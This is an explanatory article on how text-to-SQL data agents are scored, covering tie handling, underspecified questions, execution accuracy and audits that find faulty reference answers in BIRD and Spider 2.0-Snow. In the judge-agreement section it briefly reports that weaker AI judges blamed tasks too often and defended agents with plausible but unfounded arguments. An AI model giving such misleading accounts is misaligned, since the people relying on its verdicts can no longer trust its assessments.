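# Ties and underspecified questions in the evaluation of data agents

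## How a data question is asked and marked

A data agent is an AI model that answers questions asked in ordinary language about data, such as a company's records, by writing and running queries or code, often over many steps. Researchers test agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a stored answer. BIRD, one of the most widely used, contains the question "Who is the tallest superhero?"

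One BIRD question asks for the tallest hero in a superhero database. Two heroes share the greatest height, but the stored answer gives only one of them. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) put the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. All four models returned both heroes, which BIRD's scoring counts as wrong. The models read the heights correctly and differed from the people who wrote the stored answer only in how they handled the tie, which the question does not mention.

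### From a table to an answer

A database keeps its data in tables. *SQL Lesson 13*, from SQLBolt's online tutorial, describes a table's rows as instances of some kind of thing and its columns as that thing's properties. In BIRD's superhero table, each row is one hero, and the columns hold the hero's name, height in centimetres and so on. The four rows below are invented but follow the same layout.

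| superhero_name | height_cm | publisher_id |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 410 | 1 |
| Birch | 410 | 2 |
| Cedar | 188 | 1 |
| Dune | 175 | 2 |

Many questions need more than one table. A prompt in *Query and Conquer* (2025), a paper on generating database queries, includes another BIRD question, "Who is the publisher of Sauron?" The superhero table cannot answer it alone because it identifies publishers only by number. A second table pairs each number with a name. A join combines the two tables by matching these numbers, which adds the publisher's name to Sauron's row.

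A query is an instruction to compute a result from the tables, and SQL is the standard language for writing one. Spider, an older benchmark than BIRD, has some very short examples. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, the question of how many department heads are older than 56 comes with this query:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM head WHERE age > 56
```

The database counts the rows in the table `head` where the age is above 56. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning an English sentence into a query. Here the task is nearly mechanical, since each part of the sentence has an obvious counterpart in the query.

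"Who is the tallest superhero?" looks just as easy, but two different short queries fit it. The versions here are illustrations and may not match BIRD's stored text word for word. One way is to sort the heroes and keep one row:

```sql
SELECT superhero_name
FROM superhero
ORDER BY height_cm DESC
LIMIT 1
```

`ORDER BY height_cm DESC` sorts the heroes from tallest to shortest, and `LIMIT 1` keeps only the first row. In the invented table, Alder and Birch tie for tallest. The query doesn't specify how to break the tie, so it returns whichever of them the database happens to put first. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) describes the result as one arbitrary row among the tied ones.

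The alternative is to find the greatest height first and then keep every hero who has it:

```sql
SELECT superhero_name
FROM superhero
WHERE height_cm = (SELECT MAX(height_cm) FROM superhero)
```

The part in brackets runs first and returns a single number, 410. The rest of the query then keeps each row whose height equals that number, so it returns Alder and Birch. If Birch were a centimetre shorter, both queries would return only Alder. The two queries express different interpretations of the question, where an interpretation is one exact calculation that the wording can be taken to ask for. Their results differ only when the data contains a tie.

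Xu and colleagues gave their models one call per question, with a description of the tables but no access to the data in them. Data agents can usually run a query, look at the result and try again. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025), a paper on training agents for long tasks, records an attempt in which the agent must find the "money rank" of the tallest poker player. The agent first tries to sort the table of players by height, but the query fails because that table has no height column. It then finds the heights in a table of people, joins the two tables, sorts by height and keeps one row. It submits the result, 141, and receives a reward of zero.

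This time the agent deserved its zero, because it sorted the players in the wrong order. SQL sorts from smallest to largest unless the query includes `DESC`. The agent's failed first query included `DESC` but its final query did not, so it submitted the shortest player's number, although its note attributes that number to the tallest. Running queries helped the agent recover from the missing column, which produced an error message, but did not help it catch the sorting mistake, because the final query ran without an error and returned a plausible number.

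### Three benchmarks

Spider, which Tao Yu and colleagues released in 2018, covers 200 databases, and computer science students wrote its queries by hand. Yu's team published 160 of the database designs for training and development and kept 40 hidden, so that the final test measures whether a model can handle tables it has not seen.

BIRD, which Jinyang Li and colleagues released in 2023, has 12,751 queries on 95 larger databases from 37 professional fields. Many of its questions come with a line of "evidence", a hint that gives a definition, a formula or a fact about how the database stores its values.

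Spider 2.0, which Fangyu Lei and colleagues presented in 2025, bases its test on real enterprise workflows. This makes it closer than the original Spider to the longer tasks people now give data agents.

The hints that BIRD calls evidence often don't resolve doubts like the one in the superhero example. For the question "Which year recorded the most consumption of gas paid in CZK?", shown on Hugging Face, the hint is that the first four characters of a date give the year, which a model needs to know and could hardly guess from the question. The hint does not cover a tie between two years for the highest consumption, and the stored query sorts the yearly totals and keeps one row.

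A longer example comes from the revised development set that BIRD (2025) released in November 2025, after a team checked every question to correct errors and reduce ambiguity. The question in the sample entry is about the school with the highest free meal rate in Alameda County, California. Its evidence defines the rate as the number of free meals divided by enrolment, and also gives the score bands for describing the school's test results. The stored query ranks the schools with a function that gives equal schools equal rank, and keeps all those ranked first, but its last line is `LIMIT 1`, which returns only one school even if several tie. Nothing in the evidence or the question supports that line except the singular "school", which a person might well use without having checked that there is only one. The team describes ambiguity as "an inherent feature of natural language".

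### Comparing two results

The query that a benchmark stores with a question is the reference query, and its result is the reference answer. The usual way of marking is to run the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compare what comes back. Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, give the procedure in symbols. For a question about a database, the model writes a query S<sub>p</sub> and the benchmark stores a query S<sub>g</sub>. Running them gives the results E<sub>p</sub> and E<sub>g</sub>, and the model's query counts as correct when the two results are the same. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which this happens:

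execution accuracy = (number of questions with E<sub>p</sub> = E<sub>g</sub>) ÷ (number of all questions)

If the reference answer for the invented table is Alder, a model that returns both Alder and Birch scores zero, because its result has two rows and the reference has one. It gets no partial credit for including Alder, so it scores the same as a model that returns Dune. Adding a sentence about the tie does not change the score, because the comparison covers only the results.

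A model can also fail when it follows the same interpretation as the reference query and keeps a single row. Pourreza and Rafiei point out that the order of tied rows can vary from one query to another. A model might therefore sort the heroes, keep one row, get Birch and be marked wrong.

The older alternative is to compare the queries themselves. The strictest form, exact match, requires the model's query to equal the reference query character for character, after some tidying of the text. A looser form compares the queries clause by clause and ignores the order of columns and conditions. Both forms penalise differences that do not affect the result. In the Spider example, a model could write `age >= 57` instead of `age > 56`. If ages are whole numbers, the two conditions always select the same people, so execution accuracy accepts either, even though the texts do not match.

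Execution accuracy can also pass a wrong query that returns the right result by luck. Pourreza and Rafiei give the example of a question about dogs whose query leaves out the condition that the pet be a dog. The query returns the right result if the table contains only dogs, but it can fail if the table also contains cats. To try to catch such errors, Spider's version of execution accuracy runs the queries on several databases with different contents. This makes it harder for a wrong query to pass, but it doesn't help a correct query that follows a different interpretation, and the extra databases may give that query more chances to fail.

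Pei and colleagues compared both methods with human judgement on 585 model-written queries for questions from Spider and BIRD. Two experts had independently given each query the same verdict. Exact match agreed with the experts on 28% of the queries. Execution accuracy, which compares results, agreed on 56% and contradicted them on the other 44%. Pei and colleagues identify three recurring causes: results that are right but laid out differently, questions with several valid interpretations, and reference queries that are themselves wrong. Only the second is the superhero problem, so the 44% doesn't measure how often ties or other open points of calculation cause trouble.

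People also fall short of a perfect score under this marking. The BIRD leaderboard, which ranks systems by execution accuracy, lists human performance as 92.96%, based on a group of data engineers and database students. Some of the remaining seven points were surely lost to mistakes, but others may have been lost to sensible answers that differ from the stored one. The percentage does not show how many.

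### What the wording allows, what the agent chooses, what the marker accepts

A single mark of right or wrong runs together three questions that have to be answered separately.

The valid interpretations of a question depend on its wording and any context that comes with it, such as BIRD's evidence, and can be determined without running a model. "Who is the tallest superhero?" can take one name or two as its answer. The singular "superhero" suggests one, but people also use the singular when they don't know there is a tie, and two of the paper's authors judged both interpretations valid when they checked the case. The question also allows tie rules other than those in the two queries above, such as using a second criterion to separate the equally tall heroes.

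An evaluator can tell what an agent chose by looking at its query and the result. The four models in the superhero case could not see the data, so they could not notice the tie, but they wrote queries that would keep any tied heroes. An agent that can explore the database could discover the tie and then decide what to do about it, or tell the user.

Whoever stored the reference query and chose the rule for comparing results decided in advance which answers the marker accepts. In this case, BIRD accepts one particular hero. Benchmark authors could instead accept either hero, or both together, and the same four answers to the same question would then earn different marks.

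The poker agent scored zero because of a sorting error, while the superhero models scored zero for an answer that the question permits. High marks can also mislead. If a model sorts the heroes, keeps one row and happens to return the stored name, BIRD marks it correct, but the person who asked isn't told that another hero has the same height.

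## What it means for a question to be underspecified

Xu and colleagues show that a short question can have two correct answers even when no rows tie. In their example, a shop rents out two films at $6 each, one for two days and the other for six, and the question is "What is the average rental price per day?"

One way is to average the two films' daily prices, $3 and $1, which gives $2.00. The other is to divide the average price, $6, by the average rental period, four days, which gives $1.50. The first method weights the films equally, while the second weights each rental day equally because it amounts to dividing the total price, $12, by the total of eight days. The six-day film therefore counts three times as much as the two-day film in the second method.

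For n films, where film i costs p<sub>i</sub> for d<sub>i</sub> days, the two interpretations are:

A = (p<sub>1</sub>/d<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>/d<sub>n</sub>) ÷ n

B = (p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>) ÷ (d<sub>1</sub> + … + d<sub>n</sub>)

The gap B − A equals the covariance of rental period and daily price (a measure of whether the two rise together) divided by the average rental period. Here that is −2 ÷ 4, or −$0.50. The answers agree only if the daily price tends neither to rise nor to fall as rentals get longer. In Spider's film-rental database, the answers differ for every age rating. For G-rated films, the first method gives 0.668 a day and the second gives 0.597.

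### An exact definition

Researchers usually call an underspecified question ambiguous. Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues (2024), in *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!*, made an early attempt to define the term for databases. They call a question ambiguous if at least two non-equivalent queries on the database are acceptable answers to it. Saparina and Lapata (2024) adapted this definition for *AMBROSIA*, a benchmark of ambiguous questions. They assume that the tables' structure and values are known, and they ignore differences in layout.

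A question is underspecified if its wording, the data and any documentation supplied allow at least two interpretations that give different results. Let I(q, c) be the set of interpretations that question q allows in context c, and let a(D) be the result of interpretation a on database D. Then q is underspecified on D if I(q, c) contains some a and b with a(D) ≠ b(D).

A choice in a calculation is open if neither the question's wording nor its context determines it, and settled otherwise. The film question has one open choice, how to compute the average. Asking for "the average of each film's daily price" would settle it and make $1.50 a wrong answer. A definition in the shop's documentation would have the same effect. Often a single word is enough, such as "all" for ties or "distinct" for counts.

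Small differences in wording can affect whether a question is underspecified. BIRD has two similar questions about a database of molecules. One asks how many molecules have "double bonded oxygen", and both AI models that Xu's team used as reviewers interpreted this to mean that the oxygen must be part of the double bond. The other asks which molecule consisted of "Sulphur atom with double bond". The team's records list the meaning of this phrase as open, because the sulphur could be part of the double bond or the molecule could merely contain a sulphur atom and a double bond.

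The word "remain" in the definition is hard to apply, because almost any question has some far-fetched interpretation. Floratou and colleagues require only that a query be acceptable. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) requires the interpretations to be equally likely. That seems too strict, because if three askers in ten mean $1.50, a system that always returns $2.00 misleads all three. In the work that the film example comes from, two of the researchers reviewed their own test questions by an intermediate standard, which was whether a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation.

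People apply even a clear definition very differently. Floratou's team had two annotators mark the ambiguous questions among the 272 in KaggleDBQA, a benchmark with realistic databases. They agreed on about 62% of the questions, and 112 were marked ambiguous by at least one of them, which implies that both marked only about nine. Two reviewers from Xu's team rejected 75 of 307 sets of test questions that had passed every automatic check, mostly because the supposedly open wording already favoured one interpretation or because convention settled the choice.

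### Ambiguous words, vague words and missing facts

Linguists and philosophers use "ambiguous" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of someone with three sisters who says they plan to visit "one of my sisters". The phrase leaves open which sister, but it has only one meaning, whereas "bat" is ambiguous because it has two. Similarly, neither the words nor the grammar of the film question is ambiguous, but the question leaves out something that a query needs.

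Ambiguity is a property of words and sentences, while underspecification also depends on the database. An ambiguous word therefore does not always make a question underspecified. For example, "Mississippi" can mean a river or a state, but only the state fits if the database holds only states.

A vague word has borderline cases. *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks* (Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig, 2026) includes a question about how many "old and new employees" a company has, judged by hiring date. Any date could divide old from new, so the question is underspecified and has many possible readings. For the film question, a system can show a user both $2.00 and $1.50, but here it cannot usefully list an answer for every possible dividing date, so someone has to supply one.

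A missing fact about the database is a different problem from an underspecified question, and an example from Renggli and colleagues shows both. A table of people has a column `active` that holds T for true, F for false and S for suspended, and the request is for the first names of inactive people. A model that sees only the column's name may guess that the codes are Y and N, and its query will then fail to pick out the right people. An agent that can look at the column will find the codes without the asker having to decide anything. But the data does not settle whether suspended people count as inactive, so that choice is still open.

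A question can be hard to answer without being underspecified. One Spider question asks how many authors have no paper with more than 50 citations. Its meaning is clear, but the query is tricky to write, and Renggli and colleagues found that the benchmark's own query wrongly counts an author with a highly cited paper.

Xu's team separated difficulty from wording by giving models an exact description of the reference query in words, including every join, filter and tie rule. A model that fails with this description cannot write the query, while one that fails only with the original question had trouble with the wording. On 100 BIRD questions, four models got 49–74% right from the original wording and 96–100% right from the description. Underspecification accounts for only part of that gap, since the description also states which columns to return and other details that the question may omit.

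Questions at the opposite end have no interpretation. One of Dörschner's participants asked which author had the best average reader rating, but the database had no ratings.

### Three classifications

AmbiQT was the first benchmark devoted to ambiguous database questions. Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), who describe it in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, took questions from Spider and changed the databases so that each question fitted two queries. Their 3,046 examples fall into four types:

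- **Columns** (1,240 examples). "List the ids of all students" fits a column of roll numbers and a column of admission numbers.
- **Tables** (1,417). "How many singers do we have?" fits a table of artists and a table of performers.
- **Joins** (288). "What are the makers and models?" fits a query on one table and a query that fetches the makers from a second.
- **Precomputed aggregates** (101). For the average weight of each type of pet, a query can average the individual weights or read a stored average.

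All four types concern where to find a value, not what to do with it afterwards, so the classification covers neither ties nor the film question. Saparina and Lapata object to the method of construction because copying and renaming tables duplicates information. If the artist and performer tables hold the same singers, both queries return the same count, and the question is not underspecified under the definition above, even though a model still has to pick a table. Real databases do have pairs of columns with different contents, such as an arena's standing and seating capacity.

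For AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata generated 846 new databases and had people write the questions. They ran the queries to make sure the interpretations gave different results. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions of three types.

The 501 scope questions are ambiguous because of words such as "each" and "every". "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a list of classes per gym or the classes that every gym has in common. The 362 attachment questions are ambiguous because of their grammar. In "Show the writers and editors on a work-for-hire", the work-for-hire contract may apply to both groups or only to the editors. Saparina and Lapata call the remaining 414 questions vague, but in a different sense from "old employees". The answer to "Who issued CD Special?", about a savings product, can be the bank, the branch or both.

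Two queries that handle a tie differently would meet AMBROSIA's formal definition of ambiguity, but they don't fit any of its three types. Saparina and Lapata also exclude uncertainty about how to handle missing values or which columns to show, as well as words with two meanings.

Xu and colleagues started from model failures instead of designing the ambiguity in advance. They looked for BIRD and Spider questions that a model got wrong as worded but right when given the exact description, and identified the choice responsible for each failure. Two AI models then judged whether the question's wording settled that choice or left it open. The 110 collected choices fall into 14 types. The "open" column below includes cases on which the judges disagreed.

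| Choice | What the calculation depends on | Open | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column meant | Whether "owner number 130" is an account or a client | 19 | 6 |
| Missing values | Whether to list templates that no document uses, with a count of zero | 8 | 3 |
| Counting unit | Whether to average ages once per patient or once per lab record | 7 | 27 |
| Ties | Whether to return one tied row or all | 7 | 3 |
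| Aggregation level | Whether to rank districts by their best school or by the average of their schools | 6 | 2 |
| Quantifier | Whether "than any" means than one or than all | 3 | 0 |
| Relationship | Whether being on another student's friend list counts as having a friend | 2 | 4 |
| Formula | Whether age is a difference of years or completed years of life | 1 | 1 |
| Linked conditions | Whether a hydrogen atom must be part of the triple bond or only in the same molecule | 1 | 0 |
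| Cutoff | Whether a value exactly at the limit counts | 1 | 0 |
| Time | Whether the opening day counts as "after" an account opened | 1 | 2 |
| Matching values | Whether a client's payments include incoming transactions | 1 | 3 |
| Negation | Whether "does not contain fluorine" means no fluorine atom or some other atom | 0 | 1 |
| Population | Whether to leave out patients with no examination record | 0 | 1 |

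The film question doesn't specify the aggregation level. Neither does a question in the same team's tests about bytes per millisecond in music files, which a query can answer by averaging the ratios of the individual files or by dividing total bytes by total milliseconds.

The largest group of open choices concerns which column a question means, the kind of ambiguity AmbiQT covers, so real benchmark questions leave open more than the calculation. The "settled" column helps separate open choices from model errors. For the counting unit, the wording decided what to count in 27 of 34 cases, and a model that counted something else was wrong.

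Xu's classification sets aside the choice of output columns, and its examples come from only two benchmarks, so it also reflects the habits of the people who wrote them. Dörschner and colleagues instead gave 80 students a short description of a database and a problem to solve, collected 887 questions, and judged about half of them ambiguous. The most common causes were missing context (such as a reference to "my keywords"), unstated output columns and vague filters. Only three questions were unclear about which part of the database a phrase referred to, which is the main subject of AmbiQT.

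The students had not seen the tables, which probably affected what they asked. Even so, benchmark questions seem a poor guide to how often each kind of gap occurs in practice. Dörschner's list has no category for ties either. It includes "What are the five top paid departments?" because the basis for comparing pay is unclear, but the question also leaves open what to return if departments tie for fifth place.

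### Hard cases

The word "between" could include or exclude the endpoints of a range. Xu and colleagues found 255 BIRD and Spider questions that use it with no other clue about the endpoints, and 254 of the reference queries include both, as SQL's `BETWEEN` does. The two reviewing authors therefore treated the choice as settled and rejected all 17 of their date-range tests. Yet the team's collection of choices lists the same choice as open for a BIRD question about blood results "between 600 and 800".

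The authors' view is the better one for numbers and dates in a database. The convention has only one exception in 255, so a careful analyst has little reason to expect anything else. But the count comes from people who write SQL, and ordinary usage is looser. Someone who speaks of the days between Christmas and New Year may well mean to leave out both holidays. A convention with many exceptions, such as the usual treatment of ties, gives an analyst much weaker grounds for treating a choice as settled.

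Questions with singular nouns are harder to judge. A BIRD question asks for "the hero ID" of the superhero with the lowest attribute value, which several heroes share. Xu's collection lists the choice as open, since the singular suggests one hero but does not rule out a tie. It lists the choice as settled for a Spider question that asks for "the name of the nation" with the most languages, though several countries tie at 12. The two phrases are so similar that the different labels are hard to reconcile, and "open" seems right for both.

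Renggli and colleagues instead hold that "the oldest person" presupposes that there is only one. If two people share the greatest age, they argue, the presupposition is false and the question has no proper answer, much like a question about a column that does not exist. This is a fair description of the grammar, but it does not help a system decide what to return. Renggli's team lists the possible responses as returning everyone, returning one person at random or checking for a tie first, and concludes that the instructions should state which is right, which amounts to treating the choice as open.

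Another Spider question is which countries have a greater surface area "than any country in Europe". This can mean larger than at least one European country, which nearly every country is, or larger than all of them. If the database places Russia in Europe, no country meets the second condition. Here the doubt comes from the word "any", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as a disputed case of ambiguity. The question is underspecified as well as ambiguous, because convention doesn't settle which reading is meant. The 15 "than any" references that Xu and colleagues counted in the two benchmarks split eight to seven.

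In the last case, the question leaves a choice open, but the choice doesn't affect the result on the current data. Xu's team took 664 BIRD questions with an open choice and ran both the reference query and a query for the other interpretation. The two queries returned different results for 156 questions (23%) and the same result for the other 508.

Whether those 508 are ambiguous depends on what counts as a different query. Floratou and colleagues treat two queries as equivalent only if they return the same results on every possible database, so queries that handle ties differently are different even if the current data has no ties. Saparina and Lapata compare results only on the database at hand. This is easier to test, because no general procedure can decide whether two SQL queries agree on all possible data.

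The definition above follows Saparina and Lapata in requiring different results, but a choice left open by the wording and context remains open even when the current rows give the same result either way. A benchmark with a fixed database can ignore the 508 when it scores answers, but a company that runs a saved query every month cannot ignore such choices, because its data can change. For example, if every rental in a shop lasts three days, the two average prices per day are identical, but they can differ after the first six-day rental.

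## Telling a defensible answer from a mistake and from a faulty reference

When an agent's result differs from the reference answer, execution accuracy counts the result as wrong. Often the result is wrong, but sometimes the reference is, and sometimes both are right under different interpretations of the question.

The same check works for the agent's query and the reference query. The evaluator states in plain words what the query computes, then asks whether the question and its context allow that calculation. In the earlier notation, a result on database D is correct if it equals a(D) for some interpretation a in I(q, c). When the two results differ, there are three main cases.

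| Case | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | An allowed interpretation gives the reference answer, but none gives the agent's result | Leave the benchmark alone and improve the agent |
| Faulty reference | No allowed interpretation gives the reference answer | Correct the reference query, or the evidence behind it |
| Both defensible | Different allowed interpretations give the two results | Reword the question until one interpretation is left, or accept both answers |

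The agent and the reference can also both be wrong. If their errors differ, the benchmark needs a new reference, but the agent's score of zero is still correct. If they share an error, their results match and the agent earns a point for a wrong answer.

The wrong repair can introduce new scoring errors. Suppose BIRD's maintainers treated the superhero question as a faulty reference and rewrote the query to return both heroes. The four models that returned both would now pass, but a model that returned one would fail, even though the wording would still allow either answer. The opposite error is to accept two answers where the wording allows only one, which gives credit for a mistake. For this reason, Xu and colleagues separate possible reference errors from open choices. *MCI-SQL* (2026), which includes a corrected set of 412 BIRD questions, sorts the faults by what needs rewriting: the query,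 the question or its evidence, or both. Faults in the query alone are the most common.

BIRD's question about molecules with "double bonded oxygen" is a fairly clear case of a faulty reference. The wording requires the oxygen to be part of the double bond, but Xu's team found that the reference query counts every molecule that has an oxygen atom and a double bond, even if the bond joins two other atoms. The query needs another condition, but the question doesn't need to change.

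### Grades 1 through 12

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a less tidy example. A BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most "enrollees from grades 1 through 12". The reference query ranks the schools by a column called "Enrollment (K-12)", which also counts kindergarten pupils. A school with a large kindergarten could therefore come first without having the most pupils in grades 1 through 12.

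No ordinary reading of "grades 1 through 12" includes kindergarten, so on the wording alone the reference is faulty. But the evidence supplied with the question includes the hint "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12". An agent that ranks schools by the K-12 column is following this hint, so it would be harsh to call its answer a mistake. The annotator who wrote the hint introduced the error, which Jin's team attributes to a limited understanding of the term.

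Correcting only the query would therefore leave it in conflict with its own evidence. If the database has no enrolment figure that excludes kindergarten, the simplest fix is to change the question to "kindergarten through grade 12" so that it matches the existing column. Even then, a tie for first place would be a separate problem, because the question asks for "schools" but the query's `LIMIT 1` returns only one.

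### Auditing BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow

Jin's team found the kindergarten error while auditing two benchmarks. They checked 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and the 121 questions with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a variant of Spider 2.0.

An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model first reviewed each question. It ran small queries on the database to test one part of the reference at a time, for up to 30 rounds, and then wrote a report. Two of the four researchers independently checked every question the agent flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then searched the same databases for repeats of the confirmed errors. For BIRD, they also added errors from an earlier review by SQL experts at Arcwise.

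The human check mattered. The agent flagged 274 BIRD questions, and the researchers confirmed a fault it had reported in 228 of them. With the later additions, the total came to 263 of 498, or 52.8%. In Spider 2.0-Snow they found faults in 76 of 121 questions, or 62.8%. (In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an early version of the audit, the same team gave 66.1% for an older copy of Spider 2.0-Snow.)

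The audit sorts faults into four patterns, and a question can have more than one:

| Pattern | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: the query contradicts the question | The question excludes the ends of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| E2: the query misreads the data or tables | A query about schools also picks up school districts | 152 | 44 |
| E3: the domain knowledge is wrong | "Grades 1 through 12" means K-12 | 28 | 9 |
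| E4: the question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" fits a column in two different tables | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with any fault | | 263 | 76 |

Ambiguity therefore affects 30% of the faulty BIRD questions and 24% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. But E4 also covers unclear instructions about output. In at least seven of the 18 Spider 2.0-Snow cases, the reference query strips out quotation marks, which an agent can't know to do. These questions are defective, but they don't leave a calculation open to two interpretations.

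The headline error rates also include questions with defensible references, because an ambiguous question counts as an error even if its reference follows a sensible interpretation. Subtracting the ambiguous (E4) questions shows that at least 185 of the 498 BIRD questions (37%) and 58 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (48%) have a fault other than ambiguity.

One BIRD question, about which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, combines these patterns. The database stores lap times as text, so sorting puts eleven minutes before two minutes, and the reference query can pick the wrong driver. The question also doesn't specify the year of the race or whether to return the driver's name or number. Jin's team rewrote the question and the query, and added an invented driver with a third lap of eleven minutes so that a query that sorts the times as text would fail. The new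 version still has no rule for ties, although times recorded to the thousandth of a second will seldom tie.

### What correction did to the rankings

To see how much the faults matter, Jin's team drew 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They changed the query in 41 of these, the question in 19 and the evidence in 17. They then ran 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions.

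Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. Agents moved by as many as nine places in either direction. The rank correlation between the original and corrected versions was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The original 100 questions had ranked the agents much as the full development set does (a correlation of 0.85), so the sample was not unusual.

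With 100 questions, each question is worth one point, so a handful can move an agent several places. The exact positions after correction are therefore uncertain, but a 19-point gain is hard to dismiss. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SALUS*, an automated audit of the same benchmarks. They estimate that 37% of BIRD's development questions are still faulty after the November 2025 revision, and calculate that at this rate a gap of less than about five points between two systems is too small to show which is better.

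CHESS went from wrong to right on 12 questions where Jin's team corrected only the reference query. On 11 of these, the query CHESS had written for the original benchmark already matched the corrected reference, so it had been marked wrong because the original reference was faulty. CHESS also improved on 14 questions where the team had changed the question or its evidence as well as the query. Those gains are harder to interpret, because CHESS may have answered the original question defensibly or may simply have done better with a clearer one.

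Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, lost points on three questions where only the reference query changed. On two of them, the original benchmark had marked its answer correct because the agent and the annotator had both mistakenly left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that makes SQL count each item once.

Jin's team also tested whether correcting the queries is enough. When people corrected the queries but left the questions and evidence alone, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after full correction. Much of the error in the ranking evidently came from the wording of the questions and evidence, which correcting the queries can't fix.

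### A blind review from 2023

Pourreza and Rafiei had tested references and model queries the same way three years earlier. They ran two systems on Spider's 1,034 development questions and took the 102 that both failed. The systems were their own DIN-SQL, which used GPT-4, and T5-large with PICARD, a smaller model trained on Spider's examples. Two annotators judged the systems' queries and the reference queries without knowing which was which. They could build test databases to check a query, and where they disagreed, each read the other's reasons and could change their verdict.

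They judged 81.6% of DIN-SQL's queries correct, compared with 67.3% of the references and 25.5% of the other system's queries, even though DIN-SQL had scored zero on these questions.

The 102 questions are ones on which two systems disagreed with the reference. Faulty references are more common among such questions, so the results don't show that nearly a third of all Spider's references are wrong. The annotators were also the two authors. Hiding the source of each query helps, but people who built one of the systems may well recognise its style.

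The percentages also give a minimum for how often both sides were right. They fit 80 correct DIN-SQL queries and 66 correct references if four disputed cases are left out. Those counts add up to 44 more than the 102 questions, so at least 44 questions had a correct DIN-SQL query and a correct reference that did not match, and correcting the reference would have been the wrong fix for them.

### Who decides what is defensible

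All these figures depend on someone's judgement of what a question allows, and that judgement can vary widely when there are ties. One BIRD question asks for the account numbers of certain female clients, and its query keeps only one account although several qualify. Zhou's team classed this as "incorrect SQL". *SpotIt* (2025), a study that searches for databases on which two queries differ, labels a question ambiguous because neither the question nor its evidence says how to break ties. The annotation rules in *ARCS* (2026) treat returning ties as a convention of the whole dataset, so a missing tie rule does not make a question ambiguous.

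Depending on the label, the repair is to rewrite the query, reword the question, or publish one rule for the dataset. The choice of label should depend on the question's wording. Zhou's label suits the accounts question because "account numbers" is plural, but it would not suit the singular "Who is the tallest superhero?"

Different definitions also explain much of the spread between audits, whose error rates for BIRD run from 7% to over 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute 14 of 166 confirmed errors (8%) to ambiguity, compared with 30% in Jin's audit. They gave each error a single category, while Jin's team allowed several. Zhou's team also found most of its errors by comparing two releases of BIRD, keeping only questions whose wording and evidence had not changed, which excluded the questions that BIRD's team had repaired by rewording.

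Even with shared definitions, judges disagree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two judges agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Two PhD students on Zhou's team agreed on 86% of 298 questions when they judged only whether the reference was correct (κ about 0.73). Finding the cause of a failure is harder. Xu's team asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, why models had failed questions that they could answer when given an exact description. The possible causes included output columns, a different choice of column, an unstated requirement and an open choice. The two labellers agreed on 53% (κ = 0.44). GPT-6 Sol found an open choice in 35 questions and Opus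 in 16, so changing the labeller can double the count of underspecified questions.

Judges of software tasks do better. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, asked whether a coding agent's failure was its own fault or came from a defect in the task. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.93, and the best AI judge reached 0.83. This is probably because judges can examine tests and error logs for code, while no program can establish what the asker of a data question meant. Weaker AI judges blamed the task too often and defended the agent with plausible arguments. This could also be a danger with data questions, where a fluent model can defend almost any query.

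Agreement among models doesn't settle whether a reference is wrong, either. Zhou's audit has four models answer each question and treats a shared disagreement with the reference as one sign of an error. That works when the reference is missing a condition. But Xu's team found 17 BIRD questions on which all four of their models gave the same alternative to the reference, and two of the researchers judged both interpretations valid. The models had agreed on one of two valid interpretations, which is not evidence that the reference was wrong.

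Human review also reduced the number of questions counted as ambiguous. Xu's team began with 137 BIRD questions on which a different treatment of ties, counts or joins changed the answer, but the two researchers accepted both interpretations for only 79. BIRD had marked 236 of the models' answers to those 79 questions wrong, and 99 of them matched the interpretation BIRD had not used. The other 137 answers matched neither interpretation, so they would still be marked wrong if both were accepted.

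A more direct test is to have a second person write a query from the question alone. In *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), a second annotator did this for 50 clinical questions and got identical results for 46. Only one query selected a clinically different group of patients. Evidently, carefully written questions need not produce as much disagreement as there was among Xu's labellers.

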